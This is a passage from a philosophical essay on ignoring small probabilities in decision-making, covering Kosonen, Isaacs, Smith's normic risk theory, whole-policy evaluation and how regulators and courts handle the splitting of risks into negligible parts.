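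The example violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is better for everyone, it is better overall. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities should reject this principle. Otherwise, they would have to allow people to inflict arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefit, as long as each potential victim's risk was small enough.

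Adding a single person can also create the disagreement. In a simplified version of a case from Kosonen's thesis, a couple can either ensure that their future child has a life barely worth living or take a gamble that gives the child a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life and a slightly worse life otherwise. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 ignores the chance of an excellent life, so the certain option is better for the child. If many couples face this choice independently and all take the gamble, the chance of at least one excellent life is just below the cutoff with 100 couples and just above it with 101.

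Kosonen assumes for the sake of argument that any non-negligible chance of an excellent life is worth more than any number of lives barely worth living. The gamble then becomes better overall when the 101st couple joins, although it remains worse for each child. Kosonen uses this result to block the philosopher Jacob Nebel's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Nebel's argument relies on the principle that whatever is better for each person is better overall.

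Kosonen thinks that parents may still choose the certain option, because they can reasonably care more about their own child than about making the world as good as possible. But Kosonen also thinks that someone choosing on behalf of all 101 couples should take the gamble for every child. Kosonen accepts this difference between what is good for individuals and what is good overall as a drawback of ignoring small probabilities.

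## Applying the cutoff to a whole lifetime or policy

The regulator who finds a factory's danger negligible at every annual renewal could avoid the mistake by looking at all the years together. Some defenders of cutoffs recommend this as a general repair. They keep the cutoff but compare it with the total risk from a series of acts, such as a policy, a career or a lifetime. This is whole-policy evaluation, and it has three steps:

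1. Choose a class of acts, such as all the times a pedestrian will cross a road.
2. Work out the chance that at least one of them causes the harm. For independent acts with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, this is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).
3. If the total is below the cutoff, ignore the risk from every act in the class. Otherwise, count the risk from each act at its actual probability.

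The pedestrian who never looks has about a 16% chance of injury over sixty years of daily crossings, far above Buffon's cutoff. He therefore has to count the 8 in a million chance of injury at every crossing, and should look.

A total risk above the cutoff does not by itself make the acts wrong. *Against the de minimis principle* distinguishes ignoring a risk from accepting it. Someone who takes a medicine despite its likely side effects, because it does enough good, accepts the risk without ignoring it. But in a moral theory with an absolute ban on killing, the cutoff also marks where the ban begins, so a total above it does make the acts wrong.

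### Isaacs's argument from repeated choices

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith (not the Smith of the asbestos example) argued that a rational person may ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. One of his aims was to make sense of the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg game in which the player can lose money as well as win it. The total of the gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, depends on the order in which we add them, so the game has no expected utility. If we ignore the improbable outcomes, only finitely many remain, and their total is the same in any order.

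Yoaav Isaacs replied in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). Anyone who neglects small probabilities, he argued, must either violate dominance or accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. With a fixed cutoff of 1 in 10,000, we can reach the second result through repeated choices:

1. A stranger offers a woman one cent to press a button that has slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her at midnight.
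2. She ignores the chance of death. In every state that she still considers, pressing the button leaves her one cent richer, so she should press it.
3. The stranger makes the same offer for a second, independent button. Whatever she did about the first, pressing the second leaves her another cent richer in every state that she considers, so she should press that too.
4. The same reasoning applies to each further button. After 50,000 buttons she has $500 and about a 99% chance of dying at midnight.

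Smith answered Isaacs later that year in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*. Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton both hold that a person must evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and must not ignore their risks if the total is above the cutoff. On this view, the argument goes wrong at step 3, where the woman decides whether to press the second button without considering the others. Pressing all the buttons would almost certainly kill her, so she has to count the risk from each one, and a cent is not worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

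However, if the stranger had only one button, the class would have one member and she should press it for a cent. The button's danger and reward are the same in both cases. Whole-policy evaluation prevents small risks from building up unnoticed, but it does not explain why anyone should take a single such risk for almost nothing.

The repair still lets the cutoff rule out offers like the Pascal's mugger's. Kosonen's thesis opens with a dialogue in which Satan offers to toss a biased coin for Pascal. If it lands heads, Satan will create an immense number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years, after which he will make the same offer again. Even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of getting even one head is at first one in a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred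 zeros). Pascal maximizes expected utility and has no upper limit on utility, so he accepts, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Someone who evaluated the whole policy would add up the chances from all 20 million offers, find the total still negligible, and refuse.

Thinking about whole series can also lead us to reject cutoffs altogether. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If the series should guide each choice in it, we should maximize expected value in each choice, and a cutoff has no role. This argument is most persuasive for a long series of independent gambles with similar stakes, because good and bad luck tend to even out. They don't even out in Satan's offers,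 because the prize is so improbable that even 20 million attempts will almost certainly not produce it. Kosonen uses the case to show that maximizing expected utility is not always likely to be the best policy in the long run.

### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

People judge a repeated risk differently when they see its total probability. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). At the time, about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over fifty years, or about 40,000 trips, this amounts to about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

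The researchers gave some people the risk figures for a single trip and others the figures for a lifetime of driving. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 39% in the lifetime group. Support for a law requiring seat belts or airbags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. Participants reported what they expected to do, and many people who intend to wear a seat belt forget or don't bother.

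Cristóbal De La Maza, Alex Davis and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect for floods in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*. They asked people to estimate the probability of at least one flood over a long period and to make choices about insurance. One group greatly underestimated this probability and another moderately overestimated it, and those who underestimated it took more risks. When the researchers stated the total probability for the relevant period instead of the yearly one, people's estimates and choices improved.

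Grouping choices does not remove every inconsistency. Most people prefer a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, but prefer a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. The larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both pairs, so expected utility theory does not allow this pattern, which is called the common-ratio effect. Earlier research had suggested that the effect disappears when people expect to play a gamble many times. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, ran seven studies with 2,391 participants and found that, on average, the effect became smaller but did not disappear. The choices involved money, where a later win can make up for an earlier loss. A fatal accident allows no such recovery, so the results are only indirect evidence about people's attitudes to accumulating danger.

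These experiments cast doubt on Buffon's way of finding a cutoff, which was to look for a chance of death that nobody fears. A driver may not fear the next trip but still worry about the total risk over a lifetime of driving, even though that risk comes entirely from such trips. The experiments cannot establish whether the trip or the lifetime is the right unit.

### A lifetime allowance

We could apply the cutoff to a lifetime by giving each person an allowance of risk and subtracting from it every time they act. Suppose a pilot with a lifetime allowance of 1 in 10,000 flies over a town for fun, and each flight has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody on the ground. A hundred flights have a total risk of about 0.99995 in 10,000, which is just within her allowance. The 101st exceeds it by bringing the total to about 1.00995 in 10,000.

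The legal philosopher Charles Fried had a related idea in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). In his account, people who live together contribute to a common pool of risk, and each may draw on it to pursue ends that are serious enough. I may endanger you slightly by driving to work because you may do the same to me. This explains why we may impose certain risks on each other without treating them as zero. How much risk someone may impose also depends on their purpose, so a pilot flying for fun might be entitled to impose less than one delivering medicine.

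A strict lifetime allowance and whole-policy evaluation treat the first hundred flights differently. Under the allowance, the pilot can ignore the danger from these flights and has to consider the danger only from the 101st flight onward. Under whole-policy evaluation, if she is going to make 101 flights, she has to consider the danger from all of them.

This creates a sudden drop in value. Suppose each flight is worth 1 to the pilot and a death on the ground is worth −2,000,000. The expected utility of a flight is then 1 − 2 = −1, so under expected utility theory the pilot should not fly at all. Under whole-policy evaluation, a plan of 100 flights is worth 100, because the total risk is negligible, but a plan of 101 flights is worth about −101. Adding one flight that is no more dangerous than the others lowers the plan's value by about 201.

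Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes a similar jump in a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. A government is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Its health experts agree that without one, the number of extra patients in intensive care will be at least one below the number that counts as catastrophic. The government is about to conclude that the economic benefit of staying open outweighs this harm. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient than the other experts' maximum. Because he might be right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open under the rule. Stefánsson objects that one additional patient is a trivial difference from society's point of view. Similarly, a 101st flight adds very little danger, but it changes the status of every earlier flight when the policy is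 evaluated as a whole.

A suitable size for the allowance is also hard to find. At one death in 3.5 million trips, an allowance of 1 in 10,000 for the risk of one's own death would cover 350 car trips, or about five months of driving at the rate in the seat-belt study. That is too small, since people want a cutoff partly so that they can drive without worrying. An allowance of 2% would cover a lifetime of driving, but a person who never drove could then treat a single act with a 1.9% chance of killing them as negligible.

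A defender could set two limits, one for each act and a higher one for a lifetime. That would rule out the Russian roulette, but only if we can say what counts as one act. Otherwise, a person could divide the 1.9% risk into 200 smaller steps that each meet the lower limit.

### Which acts belong together

Smith and Monton's reply depends on which choices count as relevantly similar, because the rule fails again if the classes of choices are small enough. If the pedestrian groups his crossings into twelve-day classes, for example, each class has a total risk of about 0.96 in 10,000, so he can ignore the risk from every class.

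Very broad classes cause the opposite problem. If a person groups together everything she will ever do that might kill her, the risk from driving is enough to bring the total probability of death to about 1%. She would then have to count a one-in-a-quadrillion risk in full because it belongs to the same class as driving, and the cutoff would almost never let her ignore anything.

We could group acts by how they cause harm. All the pedestrian's crossings would then belong together, since the danger each time is that a car will hit him. But this would let someone ignore a large risk if it had many different causes. A company that used 1,000 chemicals, each with slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in its own way, could ignore the risk from each one, even though the total risk would be about 9.5%.

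We could also group acts by the reasoning behind them. A driver who leaves her seat belt off because this trip is unlikely to kill her could use the same reasoning on nearly every other trip, so the trips belong together. This explains why a clever choice of dates should not help the pedestrian. But a person who applies a cutoff ignores every small risk she will ever face for the same reason, which is that its probability is below the cutoff. Grouping by reasoning therefore brings us back to the class that contains everything.

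Kosonen raises the same difficulty for groups of people who each have a tiny chance of making a difference. For their choices to be counted together, they might have to be similar in kind, such as attempts to stop the same asteroid, or it might be enough that the probabilities are similarly small. Members of a group may also assign different probabilities to the same acts, so two of them could reach totals on opposite sides of the cutoff.

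### Past risks that did no harm

Suppose the pilot has made her hundred flights and nobody on the ground has been hurt. One view is that she has used up her allowance. The other is that only future flights should count, because the past ones can no longer hurt anyone.

Applying the cutoff only to future risk gives odd results for a pilot with a fixed schedule of 200 flights. At the start, the total risk is about 2 in 10,000, so she has to take the danger seriously. After a hundred flights, the total for the remaining hundred is just below the cutoff, so she can ignore it, even though each flight is still as dangerous to people on the ground as her first.

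A pilot with no schedule could always stay below the cutoff. She could sincerely plan to make a hundred more flights and then retire, change her mind after the hundredth, and make the same plan again. If she did this until she had made 10,000 flights, every plan would be below the cutoff, even though the flights together carry about a 1% chance of killing somebody.

Counting past risks prevents this, but it makes today's decision depend on events that can no longer affect anyone. It also treats a flight that killed someone the same as a safe one, since each adds a one-in-a-million risk to the pilot's total. A pilot who killed someone on her first flight would still have 99 flights left.

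Counting past exposure toward a limit makes more sense when the limit protects the person exposed. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who received 50 in each of the first two years has no allowance left for the other three, even if he is healthy. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that each dose adds to the chance of cancer later in life, so the earlier doses may still harm him. The pilot's completed flights are different because any accident on them would already have happened.

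Counting each person's past also lets a new pilot ignore a danger that an experienced one has to consider, as with Tarsney's newcomer and Huemer's juries.

A company that wanted to make 10,000 flights could get around a lifetime cutoff by hiring a hundred pilots and giving each of them a hundred flights. Every pilot would stay within her lifetime allowance, but the company's flights would together still have a 1% chance of killing at least one person. Applying the cutoff to each person's lifetime stops her from dividing a risk among her own acts or years, but an organisation can still divide it among people. Applying the cutoff to the company's total risk would prevent this, unless the company split into a hundred smaller companies.

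### Choices still to come

To add up a lifetime's risk in advance, a person has to know what she will do later, and a regulator who judges chemicals as a set likewise has to know her later decisions. Stefánsson makes this point about the precautionary principle. In one well-known version, the principle is that governments should act against threats of serious or irreversible harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. It may allow each chemical in a set but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals do not interact, so a risk manager could apply it safely only by foreseeing all future decisions and remembering all past ones. Stefánsson adds that many other decision rules have the same problem when trivial harms add up to a serious one.

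A regulator with a single cutoff for all new chemicals together would face a similar problem. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and each chemical has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If the regulator approves chemicals in the order they arrive, the first hundred use up the allowance. The 101st might be a valuable medicine, while some of the first hundred are only slightly better furniture polishes. To save part of the allowance for more useful chemicals, the regulator would need some idea of which ones chemists will invent.

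A defender can reply that the regulator needs only an estimate, and the pilot can make one too. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she will stop after 60 flights or continue to 200. Her total risk is about 1.3 in 10,000, the average of 0.6 in 10,000 for 60 flights and 2 in 10,000 for 200, so she should count the danger from today's flight. If she is 80% confident of stopping after 60, the total falls to about 0.88 in 10,000 and she can ignore that danger.

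This makes the rule usable, but it favors people who are optimistic about their own future behavior. Two pilots with the same skill and aircraft could fly over the same town, and one could ignore the danger simply because she expects to lose interest in flying. A regulator's estimate also has to cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which is the difficulty Lundgren and Stefánsson raise for applying a cutoff to a whole population.

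### One act's share of the total

Even when the total risk is well above the cutoff, each act changes it only slightly. Looking both ways this morning lowers the pedestrian's lifetime risk by about 8 in a million. If he applies the cutoff to that reduction, he will ignore it, and he can reason the same way tomorrow.

Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton's approach assumes that rational people can commit themselves to later choices. If the pedestrian can decide this morning to look every time from now on, he is choosing between a 16% risk and a much lower one, and the difference is not negligible. But if he knows from experience that his resolutions do not last, this morning's choice affects only this morning's crossing. He is then in a similar position to one of the asteroid operators, except that the choices he cannot control are his own on later days.

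He might still expect his choice today to influence later ones, since a person who finds an excuse once will probably find it again. That gives him another reason to look, but this reason depends on his psychology and would disappear if he were about to move to a city without cars.

The rule does not need any such influence if it requires him to count a risk in full whenever the total for its class is non-negligible, however little today's act contributes. Step 3 of whole-policy evaluation works this way. He then looks both ways because a risk of 8 in a million justifies spending a few seconds, whatever he expects to do tomorrow.

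Counting every contribution in this way brings back some of the very small chances that people adopted cutoffs to avoid. Kosonen considers longtermism, the view that how our acts might affect the far future matters most in the most important decisions. One objection is that a single donor has only a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. Kosonen replies that this objection fails whether or not people should consider what all the donors could achieve together. If they should, the chance is not negligible. If they should not, cutoffs allow groups to bring about disasters that they could easily have prevented, which makes cutoffs implausible.

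The second part of this reply is less decisive than the first. Someone could believe that each person should add up her own acts but not other people's. She would look both ways when crossing the road and still ignore her donation's chance of preventing a catastrophe. But she would have to explain why her own later choices, which she may be unable to control, count when other people's do not.

### Two policies below the cutoff

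Adding up risks before applying the cutoff doesn't distinguish between totals that are both below it. Suppose a town is choosing between two paints for all its playgrounds for the next twenty years. Over that period, the first paint has a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing at least one case of cancer, and the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The second contains less of the same chemical, so it causes cancer only in circumstances where the first would too. The paints are otherwise identical.

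With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the town ignores both totals and treats the paints as equally good. It therefore violates statewise dominance, as the committee choosing paint for a single playground did.

Using the ignored risks to break ties would favour the safer paint, but not if that paint cost even one cent more over the twenty years. Grouping the paint with the town's other decisions might bring the total risk above the cutoff, so that the difference between the paints would count. The choice of paint would then depend on how dangerous the town's roads and swimming pools were.

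### How regulators choose the unit

Public agencies must specify the unit, because companies and inspectors need to know what to measure. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Why De Minimis?* (2007), describes several cutoffs used in practice, including the lifetime cancer risk of one in a million that US agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency use in many contexts. Spread evenly over seventy years, this is a risk of about 1 in 26 billion per day. A regulator who assessed each day separately and used Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would permit a daily risk more than two million times as high.

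Adler also mentions the 100-year flood and the 475-year earthquake, which planners use to decide which natural hazards to prepare for. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Over thirty years, the length of a typical US mortgage, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A 475-year earthquake has a 10% chance of happening at least once in fifty years, a common estimate of how long a building will stand. The number 475 looks odd because the people who chose it started with the chance over the building's life and worked back to an annual one.

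Using a lifetime as the unit prevents anyone from dividing a cancer risk into years, but the risk can still be divided among substances. A person exposed to a hundred chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, has a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. US agencies have dealt with this by grouping some exposures. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body through a common mechanism. The agency assesses organophosphates together because they all interfere with the same enzyme in the nervous system.

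For contaminated land, the agency groups risks by site. In a 1991 directive, it told its officials to add up the cancer risks from a site's contaminants, and said that a clean-up is generally not warranted if the total over a person's lifetime is below 1 in 10,000 and there are no other serious effects. Someone who lives near two such sites could face a combined risk above that level even if the risk from each site is below it. Each of these units is a practical compromise that prevents some ways of dividing a risk but allows others.

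### Rules against splitting a project

Environmental law has had to deal with developers who deliberately split up projects. Large projects often need an environmental assessment before they can go ahead, so a developer can save time and money by presenting one large project as several small ones.

In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered an Irish law that used a project's size to decide whether it needed an environmental impact assessment. Peat extraction, for example, needed one only if it covered at least 50 hectares. Several smaller projects could therefore destroy a bog without any of them requiring an assessment. The Court noted that no peat extraction project in Ireland had ever had one, although the industry had become mechanised and the country was steadily losing valuable bogs.

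The Court ruled against Ireland. It accepted that a country may set size thresholds. But a country may not set them at a level that in practice exempts a whole class of projects, unless all the exempted projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. The Court added that developers must not be able to defeat the purpose of the law by splitting projects. This is close to whole-policy evaluation, except that the Court applied it to the threshold itself. An official with a single application for 40 hectares does not have to predict every future application, because the government must consider the likely total when it sets the threshold.

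The United States had a similar rule for federal agencies. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must prepare a detailed statement before taking a major action that will significantly affect the environment. Under regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality first issued in 1978, agencies could not make an action's effects count as insignificant by dividing the action into small parts. The Council withdrew its regulations effective April 2025, leaving each agency to rely on the Act and its own procedures.

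A month later, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully examining the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the regulator did not have to assess those effects because drilling and refining were separate projects. It also told judges to give agencies wide discretion over where to draw the line. The ruling makes it harder to challenge an agency's view of where one project ends and the next begins, though it does not permit an agency to divide one railway into a dozen short ones and assess each alone.

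## Ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Anyone who adds up risks before comparing them with a cutoff has to decide which risks belong together. The philosopher Martin Smith, who devised the asbestos case, tries to avoid that decision by changing what the cutoff measures. Naive discounting uses probability both to decide which outcomes count and to weight the ones that do. Smith still weights outcomes by probability, but he selects them by normic risk, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need. On his view, a person may ignore an outcome only if it is abnormal enough, however improbable it is.

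### A drive to the pharmacy and a lottery that kills

Smith calls an outcome abnormal if, given the evidence the person has, it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride normally takes no more than 20 minutes and today's takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a traffic jam. "Abnormal" can also simply mean rare, but a rare outcome may need no such explanation. A poker player with three of a kind will rarely face a better hand, but an opponent who has one is just lucky.

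Suppose a woman's friend has a headache. The woman can drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with a tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. Or she can get them by putting an innocent person through a lottery with one marked ticket and many blanks, in which the person dies if the marked ticket is drawn. With enough blanks, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive. Smith would be willing to drive but not to run the lottery, however many tickets it had.

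Naive discounting cannot support this preference. If the drive's risk is below the cutoff, the lottery's smaller risk is too, and the woman should choose the lottery if it saves her a few pence. Normic risk distinguishes the two. A death on the road would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran in front of the car. Drawing the marked ticket would need none, because some ticket has to come out and it could as easily be that one as any other.

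*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) draws the same contrast between making toast and a diluted form of Russian roulette. Someone picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000. Making toast could also kill the neighbour, by starting a fire, but we may use force to stop only the shooter. Smith tentatively connects this to responsibility. If making toast started a fatal fire, faulty wiring or a gas leak would be partly to blame, whereas the shooter would be fully responsible for a death.

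In the choice between the drive and the lottery, suppose curing the headache has a utility of 1 and a death has a utility of −1,000,000.

| Option | Chance of a death | Expected utility | Value when abnormal outcomes are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lottery | 1 in 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Smith's rule ranks the drive higher, although the lottery offers the same benefit with a smaller chance of the same harm. The rule therefore violates stochastic dominance. This violation follows from the preference that Smith wanted to capture, and it can be arbitrarily severe, because the rule would ignore a death on the road at any probability as long as the death remained abnormal.

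### The rule for "or"

Smith gives each outcome an abnormality rank. The most normal outcomes have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on, while impossible outcomes have an infinite rank. The person chooses a threshold and may ignore any outcome with a higher rank. The formula for an option's value is the same as in naive discounting, except that it leaves out outcomes based on rank instead of probability.

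The ranks obey a simple rule:

rank(A or B) = the smaller of rank(A) and rank(B).

"A or B" can only happen through A or B, so it needs no more explanation than whichever of them needs less. If a brake failure has rank 3 and a gas explosion has rank 5, "a brake failure or a gas explosion" has rank 3.

So nobody can divide a risk that counts into parts that all fail to count. The rank of a risk is the lowest rank among its parts, however many there are, so if the risk is at or below the threshold, at least one part is too. For the same reason, an option always has a value. Something is bound to happen, so the full list of outcomes has rank 0, and at least one outcome on it has rank 0 and therefore counts.

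This also solves the death lottery. One of the tickets must be drawn, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or … or ticket *n*" has rank 0. In a fair lottery, drawing one ticket needs no more explanation than drawing another, so they all have the same rank, which must be 0. Nobody can ignore any ticket, whatever the threshold and however many tickets there are.

Similarly, the homeowner with the drill knows only that 1 in 10,000 houses like hers has asbestos, and nothing suggests that hers is not one of them. Finding asbestos of either colour would need no special explanation, so she cannot ignore either, and drilling is worth about −9 whether or not she lists the colours separately. If a surveyor had tested the wall and found no asbestos, its presence would need explaining, and she could ignore both colours.

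### Where finer description still matters

Smith adds that a person may be able to split off one part of a risk that counts and ignore that part, even though she cannot divide the whole risk into ignorable parts.

Suppose, leaving asbestos aside, that the homeowner's drill has a 1% chance of hitting metal. The metal is almost certainly a pipe, with a utility of −20, but there is a 1 in 10 million chance overall that she hits a live artillery shell that a previous owner sealed into the wall, with a utility of −100 million. If she lists "hits metal" as one outcome, she has to count it, because hitting a pipe is normal. Its average utility is about −1,020, which makes drilling worth about −9. If she lists the shell separately, she can ignore it as abnormal, and drilling is worth about 0.8, so she should drill.

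Dividing outcomes further stops making a difference once every outcome on the list contains possibilities of a single rank. Any further parts have the same rank as the outcome they came from, so the rule keeps all of them or drops all of them, and it weights the ones it keeps by probability, as expected utility theory does. Separating copper pipes from steel ones therefore changes nothing. Smith proves that every decision has a description detailed enough to reach this point. Tail discounting has a similar stopping point.

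### Seconds, pills and people

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, applies the idea to a risk divided into short periods of time. Someone spends an hour in a quarantine facility without protection and has an 80% chance of infection. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 45,000 for each tenth of a second, which is below Buffon's cutoff. But infection in one particular tenth of a second needs no more explanation than infection in any other, so the visitor can't ignore it. If the visitor wore full protective equipment, an infection would need an explanation, such as a tear in the suit, and depending on the threshold the visitor might be able to ignore the risk for the whole hour.

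The paper is mainly about moral theories in which preserving a life comes before curing any number of headaches. Smith represents this by giving each outcome two utilities, one for deaths and one for headaches, and letting headaches matter only when options tie on deaths. Without a cutoff, these theories would forbid driving to the pharmacy if it carried even the smallest chance of a death. A probability cutoff permits the drive, but it also permits taking a painkiller at random from 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned, if each poisoned pill is listed as a separate outcome. The normic cutoff permits the drive but forbids taking the pill, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

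The rule for "or" also applies to a risk divided among people. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom would have an independent one-in-a-million chance. Using the river gives a 63% chance of harming somebody, but a probability cutoff applied to each person might forbid only the pond. Under the normic rule, harm to somebody can be normal only if harm to some particular person is normal. If harm to somebody is normal and nothing distinguishes the people downstream, then harm to each of them is normal, so the man cannot ignore the risk by dividing it among them.

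This protection is missing when each person's harm would be abnormal. Suppose 10 million drivers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident today, and each accident would need a special explanation. At least one driver will almost certainly die, and the expected number of deaths is ten. But "somebody dies" has the same rank as the least abnormal of the individual deaths, so a regulator may ignore it. Now suppose the roads are otherwise safe, but a saboteur has disabled the brakes of one randomly chosen car, whose driver will die. Any of the drivers could be the victim, so every driver's risk has rank 0. The regulator therefore has to consider the sabotage, which will kill one person, but may ignore the independent accidents, which will probably kill about ten.

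### Twenty supports

Smith raises a similar problem with a building damaged in an earthquake. Twenty supports hold up the roof. Engineers have tested each one carefully, so any failure would be abnormal, but the roof will collapse if even one fails.

The building collapses if at least one of its 20 supports fails. The collapse therefore has the lowest rank of any single failure, so if a person may ignore each failure, she may also ignore the collapse. Yet if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 such supports it would be 63%, and with 500 over 99%, but the rank would stay the same. If living in the 20-support building is worth 10 and a collapse −1,000, the expected utility of moving in is about −174, but under the normic rule its value is 10.

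Removing this fault would also remove the protection against splitting, because the two are the same property. If no risk that counts can consist wholly of risks that do not, then risks that do not count can never combine into one that does. Parfit's reactors show how serious the fault is. If every component failure would be abnormal, the normic rule lets the engineers ignore a catastrophe whether they consider one component, one day or the whole fleet. This answer is the same for every unit, but it is wrong, since a catastrophe would soon be likely.

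Smith argues that naive discounting does no better, because someone could divide the collapse into outcomes below any probability cutoff. Such a division is possible, but naive discounting counts the collapse if the person describes it as one outcome, whereas the normic rule lets her ignore it under every description. Tail discounting does better than both. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, it removes only a tiny part of the 18% and also values moving in at about −174.

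One response is to choose a stricter threshold for the building, so that the failure of a support counts. Smith admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason for it. In a paper on lexical priority, Smith allows the threshold to vary with the moral stakes, but still calls an ignorable risk with a high probability "troubling" and leaves the problem open. Higher stakes do not explain why 20 supports should be treated differently from one. The two cases differ only in probability, since a collapse would kill the same people and the failure of a single support is equally abnormal in both.

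Another response is to let people ignore an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable. Smith rejects this because anyone could divide the collapse by which support fails and in which minute until each part was improbable enough to ignore, so the probability condition would make no difference. A defender could instead apply that condition to the total probability of everything abnormal enough to ignore. For the building, this total is at least 18%, so the tenant would have to count the collapse however she described it. But she could still divide the risk among her decisions. If the 18% is the chance over a year, the chance in any one hour is about 1 in 44,000, and a tenant who decided every hour whether to stay could keep ignoring it.

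### Whether risks should add up

In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) answers critics who object that risks should add up. Suppose one person loses a bet if a die lands on 6, and another loses if it lands on 5 or 6. The second bet seems riskier, but rolling a 5 is as normal as rolling a 6, so the bets have the same normic risk. The critics also object that the original theory gives any normal outcome the highest possible risk, even an outcome that is far from certain.

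Smith responds by extending the scale upwards, so that an outcome has a higher normic risk if its failure to occur would need explaining. Lottery results go in the middle, because neither winning nor losing needs explanation. If someone hears what sounds like rain on the window and finds a wet umbrella by the door, the absence of rain would need explaining, so rain goes above the middle.

Under the revision, risks in the upper half of the scale can build up somewhat. Suppose a driver sets out on a long journey with an almost empty tank and a leaking tyre. If neither caused trouble, there would be two things to explain, so the risk that something goes wrong is higher than the risk from either fault alone. But the old rule for "or" still holds in the lower half, where ignorable risks belong, so the revision doesn't change the result for the 20 supports or distinguish between the two bets on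 the die.

Smith defends this by noting that a risk that adds up can also be divided. On an additive measure, the danger of the death lottery would shrink towards nothing as the number of tickets grew. Smith also accepts probability as another legitimate way to think about risk. This is a reasonable defence of normic risk as one meaning of "risk", but a weaker defence of a decision rule that lets people ignore an outcome because of its normic risk alone.

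### Three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson

In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) argue that Smith's rule has some of the same faults as probability cutoffs, as well as new ones. Smith replies to three objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

The objection from dominance reuses the two playground paints, except that the dangerous paint now harms only children with an abnormal genetic condition. If the committee ignores the possibility that a child has the condition, it must rank the paints as equally good, although the harmless one dominates. Smith first suggests accepting this result, because a committee entitled to ignore that possibility is also entitled to treat the paints as equal. Smith also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. Like state discounting,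 this version drops the same states from both options, so a dominated option can no longer rank first.

The modification answers the objection as Lundgren and Stefánsson state it. But as with the town's two paints, if the dangerous paint is one cent cheaper, there is no longer a tie and the committee may buy it. The committee may also choose the safer paint, because Smith lets people choose by ordinary expected utility if they prefer. Awkwardly, that freedom also permits the death lottery in the table above, which has the higher expected utility. Smith could still exclude the lottery by giving lives absolute priority over headaches, since ordinary expected utility would then recommend putting up with the headache.

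Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that some abnormal dangers are easy to deal with. They argue that doctors should not ignore diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, which are abnormal but treatable. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient had symptoms of a disease but did not have it, the symptoms would need explaining, so the disease may no longer be abnormal enough to ignore.

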